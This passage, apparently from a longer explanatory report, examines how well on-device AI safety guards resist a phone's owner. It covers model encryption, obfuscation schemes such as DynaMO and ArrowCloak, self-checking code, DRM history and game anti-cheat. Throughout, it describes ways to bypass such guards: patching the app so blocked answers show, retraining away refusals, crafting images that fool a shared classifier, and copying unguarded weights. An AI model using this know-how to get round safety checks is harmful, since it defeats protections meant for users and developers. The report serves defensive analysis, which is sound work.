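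Such a proof would prevent the forged score and keep the adapter private, but the phone would have to do extra computation to produce it. In 2019 the survey still called using these proofs efficiently in such training an open question. The proof would also cover only a finished calculation, so the app could load a different adapter afterwards. Signed reports from protected hardware are another possible remedy, but they too would have to cover the later use as well as the test. There is little research on this, since Huang and colleagues found that existing work on the security of phone AI had studied only models that do not change after installation.

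### Other people's phones

Huang and colleagues classify attackers by what they control. An input-level attacker chooses what the model receives but leaves the model and the software around it unchanged. A model-level attacker can read or change the stored model. An execution-level attacker can observe or interfere with the model as it runs. A phone's owner with root access can act as all three on that phone, but this advantage does not carry over to other people's phones.

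The survey adds that access to a local model does not by itself give control of other people's devices. Someone who edits the weights on one phone changes only that phone, and would have to attack a neighbour's phone as an outsider. The check on a cooperative owner's device can therefore keep working after strangers have taken apart an identical copy.

A copy of the classifier is more useful to an attacker who can also choose what it checks. According to Guyomard and colleagues, all Android devices share the same SafetyCore model. The sender of a message chooses the picture that the recipient's phone will check, so they could use their own device to prepare a picture that fools the classifier on the recipient's phone, without controlling that phone. The picture might stop working once Google updates the classifier.

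## What hiding and self-checking software can and cannot prevent

To replace a guard's weights or raise its threshold, an owner first has to find them. Developers can make this harder by encrypting the model file, disguising the code and the model's structure, or using white-box cryptography, which tries to hide a key inside a running cipher. They can also write programs that check themselves for changes. These methods need no special hardware, but each assumes there is something the owner can't see, understand or control.

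### Encrypting the model file

An encrypted model file is useless to someone who only copies it out of an app. The developer encrypts the weights before releasing the app, and the app decrypts them when it starts the model. This protection works only if the device's owner can't find the key or read the weights once the app decrypts them.

The second assumption fails on a phone whose owner has root access. A chat model chooses each token by multiplying its weights with numbers that represent the text so far, so the weights have to be in memory in a usable form while the model writes. Even if the app decrypted one layer at a time and erased it afterwards, all the weights would pass through memory before the first word appeared, because a typical chat model uses every layer for every token. The owner doesn't need to find the key, because the app decrypts the model for anyone who starts it.

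Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly with encrypted numbers, could keep the weights encrypted throughout. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMO*, consider cryptographic methods of this kind too demanding for models on phones. Homomorphic encryption would also leave the answer encrypted, so the phone would need a key to read it, and in the standard design that key would decrypt the weights too.

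*NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, cites a study by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected. The researchers could defeat the protection in 66% of the remaining apps, so only about 20% of all the apps' models would have stayed hidden. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another project, in which an automated tool reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps despite encryption and disguised code. Most of these models were probably smaller than today's chat models, but a chat model also has to be decrypted before it can run.

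### White-box cryptography

An ordinary cipher mixes its key into the data in repeated rounds, so someone who watches the phone's memory can see the key. A white-box version replaces those rounds with large lookup tables that the developer calculates from the key in advance. The developer also scrambles each table's output and builds the reverse scrambling into the next table, so the key never appears in memory by itself.

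White-box encryption hides a key inside lookup tables, which works only if nobody can recover the key from them. Researchers broke the first published white-box version of AES, the most widely used cipher, within a few years, and others have since extracted keys from media players. Even an unbroken design would not keep a model's weights secret, because the hardware's owner can run the tables to decrypt the model without learning the key, and the decrypted weights still end up in memory.

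### Disguising the code and the model

*Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) defines software obfuscation as changing a program into an equivalent one that is hard to understand. For example, a developer could give every part of a guard a meaningless name and calculate its threshold of 0.5 from several numbers scattered through the code. Obfuscation assumes that the owner must understand the program to change it.

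Researchers have applied the same idea to models. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) hides the information that a model file normally gives about each layer, such as its type, settings and weights. It also adds layers and false connections that don't affect the result. This hinders tools that read the stored file, but the phone still has to use the correct weights when the model runs. Zhou, Chen and colleagues examined ten running models protected this way and recovered an average of 98.76% of the weights.

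Their own scheme, DynaMO, never restores the original weights. Suppose that two neighbouring layers multiply an input *x* by *W*<sub>1</sub> and then by *W*<sub>2</sub>. DynaMO multiplies the first set of weights by a secret number *a* and divides the second by it, and the two changes cancel out:

(*W*<sub>2</sub>/*a*)(*aW*<sub>1</sub>*x*) = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*

If *a* is 0.5, the first layer's weights are halved and the second layer's are doubled. Someone who reads either layer sees the wrong numbers, but the model's outputs stay the same apart from tiny rounding errors. After scaling, the attack recovered 52.52% of the weights, down from 98.76%.

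That figure only shows how well DynaMO resists an attack designed for an older scheme. It also counts only weights that match the originals. An owner who copies all the altered weights and the program that runs them has a working model without needing the originals.

| Scheme | Reported benefit | Reported cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more time, 20% more memory and 3.2 to 59.8 MB of storage | Correct weights appear when the model runs |
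| DynaMO | Weights recovered fall from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory | Altered weights still form a working model |
| CustomDLCoder | No separate model file to find | Developer has to generate and ship program code for each model | Researchers have rebuilt models from other compiled programs |
| ArrowCloak | Defence improves by a factor of 6.5 | About 46% more time than the same arrangement without the disguise | A 2026 attack produced accurate copies |

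The benefits and drawbacks in the table come from the July 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues. Zhou, Chen and colleagues call DynaMO's extra memory use negligible, but they compare it with ModelObfuscator, which already increases memory use by about 20%. The survey also covers two schemes that depend on hardware. One of them, NNSplitter, keeps 0.002% of a model's weights in protected hardware, and without those weights the model's accuracy falls to 10%.

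ArrowCloak is one of several schemes that try to hide a language model's weights with some help from protected hardware. The phone's ordinary processor multiplies the input *X* by disguised weights *W* + *R*, where *R* is a secret mask. The protected hardware then subtracts *XR*, which leaves the correct result *XW*. A completely random mask would hide *W* well, but calculating *XR* would then take as much work as calculating *XW*, and the protected hardware is too slow for that. Designers therefore use masks with a simpler structure, or reorder and rescale the columns of *W*.

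These shortcuts reveal information about the weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that eight published schemes combine the same four basic operations. Developers usually make a private model by retraining a public one, so the two sets of weights remain similar, and none of the four operations fully hides this similarity. Using the public model and a small amount of data, the team made accurate copies of models protected by ArrowCloak and two other schemes published in 2025. ArrowCloak's designers had built it to resist an earlier attack that also compared private weights with public ones.

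Many of these schemes change their keys regularly so that an owner can't learn much from any one key. In this attack, the owner used those changes to compare several differently disguised versions of the same weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues added two operations that made the attack's copies, on average, no better than copies made without seeing any weights. They tested this defence only against their existing attack, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and do not claim it is secure in general.

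### Programs that check themselves

A self-checksumming program reads its own code while it runs, calculates a short number (a checksum) from it, and compares the result with the expected value. A single comparison is easy to remove. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes stronger designs with hundreds of overlapping checks hidden throughout a program. Some designs also use the checksums in the program's ordinary calculations, so a wrong value makes the program fail much later and the cause is hard to trace. An owner who wants to change one instruction then has to deal with nearly all of the checks at once.

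These checks work only if the code a program reads from a memory address is the same code the processor runs from that address. Many processors handle data reads and instruction fetches separately, and the operating system helps direct both. Wurster and colleagues altered an operating system so that a program read an untouched copy of its code while the processor ran a changed version. Every checksum was correct, and the program ran at full speed. They didn't have to find or understand any of the checks.

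The demonstration used processors from the early 2000s, and verified boot on a phone would make the operating system harder to alter. An owner who has only repackaged an app would still face the whole network of checks. But these checks are designed on the assumption that nobody has the kind of control that root access gives the owner.

Checksums also cover only the parts of a program that don't change as it runs. A developer can calculate the correct checksum for a guard's code before releasing it, but not for a personal adapter that the phone trains overnight.

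### What perfect hiding would mean

These disguises come from practical engineering, but cryptographers have also studied how much any disguise could hide. Under their strictest standard, the virtual black box, an attacker who has an obfuscated program's code can feasibly learn only what they could also learn by giving the program inputs and reading its outputs. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can meet this standard for every program.

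Their proof uses programs that can recognise themselves. Choose two secret random strings of *k* bits, α and β, and write a program *F* with two modes:

- In the first mode, *F* takes a string *x*. It returns β if *x* = α, and 0 otherwise.
- In the second mode, *F* takes another program *P* and runs it on α. It returns 1 if *P*(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send inputs to *F* will almost certainly get nothing but zeros. To get β in the first mode, they have to guess α, and *n* guesses succeed with a probability of at most *n*/2<sup>*k*</sup>. If *k* is 128, a trillion guesses have a chance of about 3 × 10<sup>−27</sup>. The second mode doesn't help, because they would have to supply a program that turns α into β without knowing either. They therefore can't distinguish *F* from a similar program *G* whose first mode always returns 0.

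Someone who has the code can easily tell *F* from *G*. They set their copy of *F* to the first mode and give it to the second mode as the program *P*. The result is 1, while the same test on *G* gives 0. They don't have to understand the code to learn this, and they could not have learned it from inputs and outputs alone. No disguise can prevent this, because a disguised *F* must still do what *F* does. The full proof also covers programs that accept only short inputs and so can't take their own code as input.

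*The impossibility of obfuscation with auxiliary input or a universal simulator* (2014) describes the programs in this proof as contrived and notes that researchers still don't know which ordinary programs can become black boxes. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* gives an example of programs that can: point functions, which respond to only one input, much like a password check. But *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) cites proofs that some encryption programs can't become black boxes if the attacker has certain extra information.

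Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker standard. It requires that nobody can feasibly tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and give the same output for every input. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve this for programs in general. The method is secure if four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

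Suppose one version of a guard stores its threshold as a labelled number, while another version of the same size spreads the threshold through its calculations. After this kind of obfuscation, the first version reveals no more than the second. But if the owner can work out the threshold by testing many inputs, obfuscation can't hide it in any version.

Neither result shows how hard it is to change a particular guard on a particular phone. Barak and colleagues proved that some programs can't become perfect black boxes, but a guard may not be one of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai's method is far too slow for a language model. Both results also concern what someone can learn from a program, while a phone's owner may only want to stop the guard from blocking an answer.

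### Hiding a secret and enforcing a decision

Suppose a developer could turn a guard classifier into a perfect black box, so that its weights and threshold stayed secret. When the classifier returned "block" for a question, the phone's owner could still change the app to display the chat model's answer. Obfuscation can protect a secret even when the owner controls everything around it, but a safety check has to make the phone withhold the answer, and the owner controls the part of the phone that would do so.

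The same difference affects how researchers test these defences. Zhou, Li and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" owner, who runs the protected model correctly and only tries to learn its weights. That assumption is reasonable for studying model theft, but someone who wants to remove a safety check has no reason to run the program correctly.

A developer could reply that the check should be entangled with the model, so that removing the check breaks the model too. Ideally, the guard, the gate and the chat model would be inside a single black box that takes in a question and returns either an answer or an apology. This would be much better than hiding the guard alone, because the owner would find no separate gate to change and no unscreened answer in memory.

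Even then, the owner could try different wordings for as long as they liked, and if the program counted failed attempts, they could restore an earlier copy to reset the count. They could also switch to an open-weight model whose refusals someone else had removed. The black box would restrict access to one developer's model, which matters most when that model can do something freely available ones can't.

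Nobody knows how to build such a black box for a language model. Indistinguishability obfuscation, if it were fast enough, would make the combined program as hard to take apart as any program of the same size that gives the same answers. But nobody knows how hard it would be to take apart even the most resistant of those programs.

Existing forms of entanglement are more limited. A program that uses its own checksums in its calculations works correctly only if its code is unchanged. MMGuard, which checks a model's hash at start-up, also makes the model depend on a key from the app. Neither method makes a particular answer depend on whether a check has judged that answer safe.

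A developer could make the guard harder to bypass by training the chat model to depend on the guard's internal calculations for each question. For example, the guard might produce 1,000 numbers describing the question, and the chat model would write nonsense without them. The device's owner then couldn't delete the guard without breaking the chat model. They also couldn't reuse the numbers from a harmless question, because those would describe the wrong text. But they could keep the guard and retrain the chat model to answer well even when the numbers indicate danger.

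This retraining might work, because Hossain and colleagues removed most trained refusals without much loss of ability, even though the same weights produce the refusals and the abilities. A guard deliberately entangled with the system's abilities might be harder to remove, but this would need testing against people who can retrain the whole system.

Entangling the guard with the chat model would also make ordinary maintenance harder. A developer whose separate guard blocks harmless questions about snooker can adjust its threshold or replace it. But if the chat model depends on the guard's calculations, the developer may have to retrain and test both.

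### How much delay these methods buy

Hiding and self-checking can still be worthwhile. Someone who can open an app's files but can't analyse a running program won't be able to decrypt an encrypted model. Disguised code takes longer to understand, and a developer who changes the disguise with each release can make published bypass instructions out of date. These obstacles may stop a casual owner who would have followed an easy guide.

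There is little evidence on how long the delay lasts. ModelObfuscator was published in June 2023, and a successful attack on it in October 2024. The attack on ArrowCloak was published about a year after the scheme itself. These intervals only measure the time until researchers published an attack, so they are weak evidence of how long a skilled person starting today would need. Some theoretical work calculates a minimum effort for defeating self-checking programs, but it assumes that attackers can't distinguish small pieces of checking code from the rest of the program, and the attack by Wurster and colleagues didn't require looking for those pieces.

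The skill an attacker needs is also hard to measure, and it falls when someone automates the work, as with the tool that reused models from 1,250 apps. A useful test would give the same protected app to people of different skill levels and record how many removed the check and how long they took. The studies of these schemes instead report the share of weights recovered, the similarity of a model's structure or the accuracy of a copy.

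Those are sensible measures of theft, which has received most of the attention. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that half of the published defences for models on devices aim to protect intellectual property, while about a quarter of the published attacks target it. They found no defences against some other kinds of attack, including altered inputs that make a model give the wrong result, although these made up about a third of the attack research.

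## What digital rights management shows

Film, music and software companies have tried for decades to control copies on their customers' machines. Their technology, digital rights management (DRM), has faced determined attackers since the 1990s. A laptop that plays an encrypted film must receive both the film and the means to decrypt it, but the film company wants to stop the laptop's owner from copying the film. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, says that the PC's owner is the "enemy" from the seller's viewpoint. A developer who relies on a check running on a phone to restrain the phone's owner is in the same position.

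### From licence request to screen

When a subscriber presses play on a laptop, the browser starts to download the film in short segments, which the streaming company encrypted in advance. *What Is Widevine DRM?*, a guide from the video hosting company Kinescope, explains the next steps for Widevine, Google's DRM system. A decryption module in the browser requests a licence from a server. The server checks that the subscriber may watch the film and sends the key. The module then decrypts the film frame by frame as it plays, without passing the key to the web page's own code.

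A licence can also contain rules. *Copyright and DRM* describes an older Windows system in which the licence stated how many times a customer could play a song or whether they could burn it to a CD. The company relied on the player to enforce these rules.

If the laptop sends the picture to a separate screen, another system called HDCP encrypts it on the cable. *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that HDCP also lets the device at each end check that the other has a licence. The screen still has to show an unencrypted picture, which anyone can record with a phone.

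*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) says a digital rights management system must prevent the customer from removing the encryption, copying the player to another machine, breaking the licence's rules or separating those rules from the film. The last requirement is the problem of separable checks again, since a film plays just as well without its rules.

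### Three leaked secrets

The designers of the DVD added its copy protection, the Content Scrambling System (CSS), at the last minute because Hollywood would not release its best films without it. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, worked out the secret cipher and wrote a program that decrypted DVDs. The keys were 40 bits long, which should have given about a trillion possibilities, but poor design reduced the effective length to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. New keys would not have helped much, because a computer could quickly try them all, and the designers could not put a better cipher on the discs and players that people already owned. Lawyers obtained injunctions against websites that carried the program, and in response people printed it on T-shirts and put it in songs.

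The designers of AACS, which protects high-definition discs, planned for leaks. Each player holds secret device keys, from which it calculates processing keys. A processing key unlocks a disc's title key, which unlocks the film. Princeton CITP explained in February 2007 that attackers value these keys differently because a title key opens one film, while a player's device keys open every disc that the player can play. That month, a forum member published a processing key from a software player. It apparently opened every HD-DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market because of a quirk in how the designers had chosen the keys.

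The organisation that runs AACS could make the leaked key useless for future discs, but not for discs already approved and sold. It was also reluctant to block the affected players because honest customers used them too. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) describes the compromise, in which the players' makers issued free updates with new keys. They also had to restructure their software so that attackers couldn't simply repeat the previous analysis, and the whole response took several months. The post predicted that attackers would extract the new keys within about three weeks. *Latest AACS revision defeated a week before release* (Li, 2007) relayed a report in mid-May, about six weeks after the announcement, that someone had already defeated the new version, before the first films to use it were in the shops.

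Princeton CITP argued that the attackers' reaction time decides whether it is worth continuing to change the keys. If the organisation changed its keys every twelve weeks and attackers needed three weeks to respond, its newest discs would be safe for a quarter of the time. The next leaked key would then open those discs too.

HDCP failed more completely, because every device's keys come from one master key. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) had warned that someone with the keys of a few dozen devices could calculate the master key. In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online, and Intel, which developed HDCP, confirmed that it produced working device keys. Blocking a device key then achieved little, since anyone with the master key could make another. The designers' remedy was a new version of the whole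 system. Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012) notes that version 2 uses standard encryption, but that most televisions probably still ran version 1.

The HDCP leak may have enabled less piracy than the DVD program did. A news report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) noted that using the key required custom hardware, whereas anyone with a computer could run the DVD program.

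### Why revocation works for broadcasts

*Copyright and DRM* describes a pay-TV system, Eurocrypt, that could cut off one subscriber out of ten million with fewer than fifty messages. The system arranged its subscribers' smartcards in a binary tree, and each card held its own key and the key of every group above it. To cut off a card that pirates had copied, the operator chose a new master key and encrypted it for the half of the subscribers who did not share that card's largest group. The next message covered half of the remaining subscribers, and so on, for about 24 messages. The other messages replaced the group keys that the copied card knew.

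Withholding keys works for broadcasts because the viewer needs a new key to watch tomorrow's programme. A chat model stored entirely on the phone needs nothing more from its developer, so the developer has no key to withhold. The developer can refuse to send later models to an altered app, but the old model will still answer questions. Revoking keys under AACS likewise could not protect discs that people already owned.

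### Streaming protection since 2024

Streaming companies have more control than disc makers because a player normally has to request a licence each time it plays a title. A licence server can refuse a browser whose decryption module has a known weakness. *DRM Announcements*, a record kept by the DRM vendor Axinom, shows that Google replaced the Widevine modules in desktop browsers three times in about fifteen months, each time because of security issues.

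| New module reached Chrome's stable version | Date set for disabling older modules | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 78 |
| 4 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 85 |
| 28 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 84 |

The gap of nearly three months gives honest customers time to update, but an old module still works in the meantime. Google also revokes individual devices daily. Streaming companies can make exceptions, and in 2024 they could accept the old module from customers on Windows 7 or 8, who couldn't install the new one, if they were willing to risk losing films.

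Axinom also records that Chrome on desktop computers stopped storing licences for offline playback in September 2025. A downloaded film with a stored licence is the closest DRM equivalent of a chat model running in flight mode, and Google removed that option on the machines that owners usually control most fully.

Frequent updates have not ended the leaks. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) repeatedly used one Widevine licence on different desktop devices with real streaming services. The same year, an anonymous account published certificates for PlayReady, Microsoft's DRM system. These signed documents give a device permission to play films, and Microsoft can revoke them. Red Hot Cyber's *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025) reports that the leak included certificates for both the hardware-based and software levels.

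Whether a company revokes certificates is partly a business decision. Bournemouth University CERT's *Microsoft PlayReady deficiencies / content key sniffing on Windows* (2024) includes a complaint from researchers who found that Microsoft had revoked none a year and a half after they reported a weakness in a Polish streaming service. By their account, Microsoft said it revokes certificates when there is a lot of actual piracy or strong pressure from film owners.

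A server also has to recognise which devices to refuse. According to Streaming Media's *License-Layer Security*, pirates use credentials from real players and valid accounts, so their requests look normal to the licence server.

### One copy for everyone

Biddle and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, argued that protection on customers' machines can't stop determined copying. They made three assumptions: some users will be able to copy anything that a company distributes widely, users will copy things if it is possible and interesting to do so, and users have fast connections to one another. Under these assumptions, one person who extracts a copy can supply everyone else, including people with no technical skill.

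The number of customers makes that first extraction hard to prevent. If each of *N* customers independently has a small chance *p* of extracting the film, then

*P*(at least one extraction) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people have a copy-protected film and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting it. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is 99.995%. Making the protection ten times harder to defeat reduces this to 63%, but if the film then reaches ten million people, the probability returns to 99.995%.

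The paper's argument is more qualified than its reputation suggests. It says that even weak protection can be highly effective if people share files only within small, isolated groups. It suggests that the speed at which copies spread might matter more than the details of the protection, and calls for measurements of that speed. It also distinguishes between an extracted film and a technique for extracting films. A technique that works on one player may fail on the next, but the CSS program worked everywhere.

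Most of this argument applies to a model's weights. Someone who copies a chat model out of an app, without its guard, has an ordinary file that other people can run without having to defeat the guard themselves. If the model's training still makes it refuse some requests, one skilled person can edit the weights before sharing them. The file may also be smaller than a film. Apple's 3-billion-parameter model should take up less than a gigabyte, while a DVD film takes about four. Recipients need suitable software, and a model built for one company's system may need converting first. An iPhone runs only signed code, so some recipients would have to use a laptop.

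The copied weights also keep working after any number of app updates. Published instructions for disabling a guard can stop working after an update, and each owner has to follow them on their own phone.

The assumption that people want copies is weaker for models. A copied film saves the viewer money, whereas many owners have no reason to want a model without its guard, although false alarms can give them one. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that restrictions make a purchased song less useful than an illegal copy, so stronger protection can push customers towards the copy. A guard that blocks questions about purifying water while camping could similarly push owners towards unguarded models. If more people looked for these models for harmless reasons, more people would share them, and somebody with a harmful purpose would find one more easily.

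### What a short delay is worth

Companies still pay for DRM because a few weeks of protection can be valuable. The best evidence comes from Denuvo, a protection system that many publishers add to PC games. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest PC game shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some games lost their protection within days and others kept it for months. Volckmann treated this timing as random and compared the games' revenue before and after they lost protection. He estimated revenue from user reviews and player numbers because he did not have sales figures.

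Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports his estimates that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if someone defeated the protection in the first week, but only about 5% if it took six weeks. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, a delay from the first week to the seventh would therefore be worth about $1.5 million. After twelve weeks the loss was close to zero, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. Across the games, Denuvo protected 15% of revenue on average, with a median of 20%.

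These estimates depend on the timing being close to random. If attackers worked first on the most popular games, the comparison could mix the effects of piracy and popularity. The sample also includes only games whose publishers chose to pay for Denuvo, presumably because they expected piracy to cost them money. Even so, the decline over time is plausible, since most people who want a new game buy it early. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with little loss, and might gain customers who dislike it.

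Protection for live sport may need to last only a few hours. The head of a DRM company explains in Streaming Media's *The State of Live Sports Streaming Piracy in 2026* (2026) that a match loses much of its value once people know the score.

Streaming companies also limit what a successful attack can obtain by sending their best video only to devices with hardware-backed protection. Widevine's L1 level decrypts video in protected hardware, and its L3 level decrypts it in software, which has to hide the key with methods such as white-box cryptography. Kinescope reports that L1 devices can receive 4K video, while services often limit L3 devices to 480p or 540p. A 480p picture has about a twentieth as many pixels as a 4K one, so someone who defeats only L3 gets a much poorer copy.

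The server makes this choice before it sends the film, so the arrangement works better than a quality limit inside the player. It also gives companies a reason to support better hardware. Axinom's *Hardware-backed DRM in Chrome on Windows* explains that Chrome gained hardware-backed playback on some Windows 11 computers in version 142. A model developer could similarly send a more capable model only to devices with protected hardware and a weaker one to all others. However, a single extraction from a better-protected device would still release the stronger model, and the PlayReady leak shows that hardware-level secrets can also get out.

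### The law against circumvention

When technical protection fails, companies turn to the law. Section 1201 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998, generally makes it illegal to bypass technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. After the HDCP leak, TechSpot reported that Intel still expected HDCP to be effective, partly because Intel could take legal action against anyone who made a device that used the leaked key. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* describes how the code-sharing site GitHub removed a Widevine decryption project in April 2025 after a complaint from the video service OnlyFans.

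The law works best against businesses and large websites, which are easy to find and have something to lose. It has been much less effective at suppressing a secret once it has been published. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* describes attempts in 2007 to shut down websites that had published the AACS key, when it had already spread across the web. Legal action against unguarded models would probably have a similar result. Large hosting sites might remove the files, but people who already had them could share them elsewhere.

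Section 1201 can also restrict people who test safety checks. Every three years the US government considers exemptions, and in 2024 researchers requested one for work on the trustworthiness of AI systems. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that this included research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption. She accepted that the subject was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of online platforms, not from section 1201. Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research* explains that an exemption would therefore not have solved them. The Library of Congress accepted her recommendation, but an official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the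 research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

That reasoning fits a cloud model, where the company decides who can use its server. It fits a local model less well, because a researcher who wants to examine an encrypted guard on their own phone already has the file and is blocked by the encryption. Section 1201 might cover that encryption, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. A guard that only screens answers also may not count as controlling access to a copyrighted work. The next review should come in 2027. Until then, the uncertainty probably matters more to researchers who publish under their own names than to people who share altered models anonymously.

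### Where a film and a model differ

DRM does nothing for the person watching a film, but when a local safety check protects a phone's owner, the owner will want to keep it even if an unguarded copy of the model is easy to find. Publishing a single unprotected copy can therefore ruin a film's protection but leave a model's check useful on most phones.

The harm from a copy is different too. One copy of a film can replace sales to anyone who would have paid, so the number of downloads is a rough guide to the studio's loss. A model without its check does no harm until somebody uses it harmfully, and that person might have done the same with another model. The additional harm from a leaked model is roughly

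Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (harm person *i* does with the leaked model − harm person *i* would do with the best alternative),

where the sum covers everyone who obtains it. If 100,000 people download the model to write jokes that the guard would have blocked, they add almost nothing to this total. Someone who uses it to write threatening letters also adds little if a freely available model would write them equally well. But one person who gets expert help with a weapon that no other available model would provide could cause far more damage than the model was ever worth to its developer. A studio can't lose more than the film would have earned.

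Delaying a break also has a different value for AI models than for games. A game's sales fall after its release whether or not anyone defeats the protection, so the publisher knows roughly when protection stops mattering. A model's dangerous abilities stay dangerous, but other models may come to have them too. If a free model with the same abilities appears after six months, a check that held until then has prevented most of the harm it could have. Otherwise, a leak in the seventh month can still do nearly as much harm as one on the first day.

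## What game anti-cheat shows

A film company has little contact with a disc after selling it, but an online game needs the company's server for every match. Game companies can therefore keep important decisions off the player's machine, and the usual design rule is that the server decides what happened in the match while that machine only sends requests. *Challenges of Securing Massively Multiplayer Online Games* (2023) explains that users have the most control over the program on their own machine, and that developers increasingly compare what that program sends with the server's record.

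Suppose characters in a shooting game can run at up to 6 metres per second and the server updates the match 20 times a second. A character can move at most 0.3 metres between updates. If an altered copy of the game sends a request to move a character 40 metres at once, the server rejects it. The cheater can make their own screen show the character anywhere, but the other players' machines draw it at the position the server sends.

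Aiming is harder to check. When a player fires, their machine sends a direction and the server calculates whether the shot hits. A very good player and an aimbot, a program that aims automatically, can send the same direction at the same moment, and the game's rules allow that shot. The aimbot can find its target because the player's machine has to receive opponents' positions to draw them. The server can withhold the position of someone on the far side of the map, but it has to send the position of someone about to come round a corner slightly before they become visible, or they would appear too late. Wallhacks, which show opponents through walls, use this information. With an offline chat model, the phone holds the whole model and the finished answer, so a server can't withhold information or determine the result.

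### Programs that guard the player's machine

Anti-cheat software on the player's machine tries to stop cheating that the server can't detect. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) describe the main methods in *Anti-Cheat*. The simplest programs compare the game's files with expected hashes, look for other software that reads the game's memory, and block tools for analysing a running program.

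Anti-cheats that run as ordinary programs have the same weakness as the self-checking programs that Wurster and colleagues defeated. The security blogger s4dbrd explains in *How Kernel Anti-Cheats Work* that an ordinary program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for all its information about the system. A cheat running in the kernel can therefore give the anti-cheat false data.

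Companies responded by moving their anti-cheat into the kernel as a driver, a type of program that usually lets the operating system control hardware. Windows normally loads only signed drivers. Microsoft signs the anti-cheat companies' drivers but not the cheats, so the anti-cheat starts with higher privileges than the cheats. But some signed drivers from hardware makers contain security flaws that cheat developers use to get their own code into the kernel. Anti-cheats block the flawed drivers they know about, but a cheat that loads first may be able to hide. Riot Games therefore loads Vanguard, the anti-cheat for its shooter Valorant, when Windows starts.

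Secure Boot, the PC's version of verified boot, acts even earlier and allows only trusted software to load at start-up. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that can record what loaded and sign the record. Secure Boot also makes some cheats easier to detect. EA, the publisher of the Battlefield games, says Secure Boot should keep vulnerable drivers from running, so finding one on a PC with Secure Boot on is a sign that something is wrong.

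| Defence | Weakness it answers | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Server checks each request | Altered games can ask for impossible moves | Automated aim and wallhacks |
| Memory and file scanning | Cheats can read or change the running game | Cheats in the kernel can falsify what the scan sees |
| Kernel driver | Ordinary programs can't see cheats in the kernel | Cheats can use flawed drivers or load first |
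| Secure Boot and a TPM | Cheats can load before the driver | Faulty firmware and separate hardware |
| Account and hardware bans | Players can return after a cheat fails | New accounts and disguised hardware |

Some cheats run on separate hardware. A direct memory access (DMA) card plugs into the PC and reads the game's memory without going through the processor or Windows. Anti-cheats check connected devices, so makers of these cards disguise them as ordinary parts such as network cards. Other cheats only read the picture on the screen and send simulated key presses, so they never access the game's memory.

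Each step costs the cheater more. According to s4dbrd, a cheat that runs in the kernel might cost $30 a month, while a custom DMA setup costs hundreds of dollars and takes considerable technical knowledge to configure.

Game companies can also make cheats harder to reuse. *Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025) describes a system that gives each player a slightly different build of the game and changes it periodically. Cheat developers then have to adapt their cheat to every build or find a harder method that works on all of them. A local guard could be varied in the same way, so that instructions for disabling it on one phone would not work on another.

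### The price of a working cheat

Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues used the market for cheats to measure how well these defences work. They also ran 14 tests on 11 popular shooting games in late 2023. One test altered the game's files, and others tried to insert code into the running game or load an unapproved driver. They ranked the games by how many attempts each game stopped or detected and how severely it responded. They did not test detection on the server.

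The researchers then collected prices from 21 websites that sell cheats, usually by subscription. Prices ranged from about $10 to $240 a month. They also checked nine sites for 37 days to see which cheats the sellers listed as working.

| Game | Rank of its local defences | Where the anti-cheat runs | Average time cheats were working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1st | Kernel, from start-up | 50.0% |
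| Fortnite | 2nd | Kernel | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3rd | Kernel | 87.7% |
| Overwatch 2 | 6th | Ordinary program | 73.8% |
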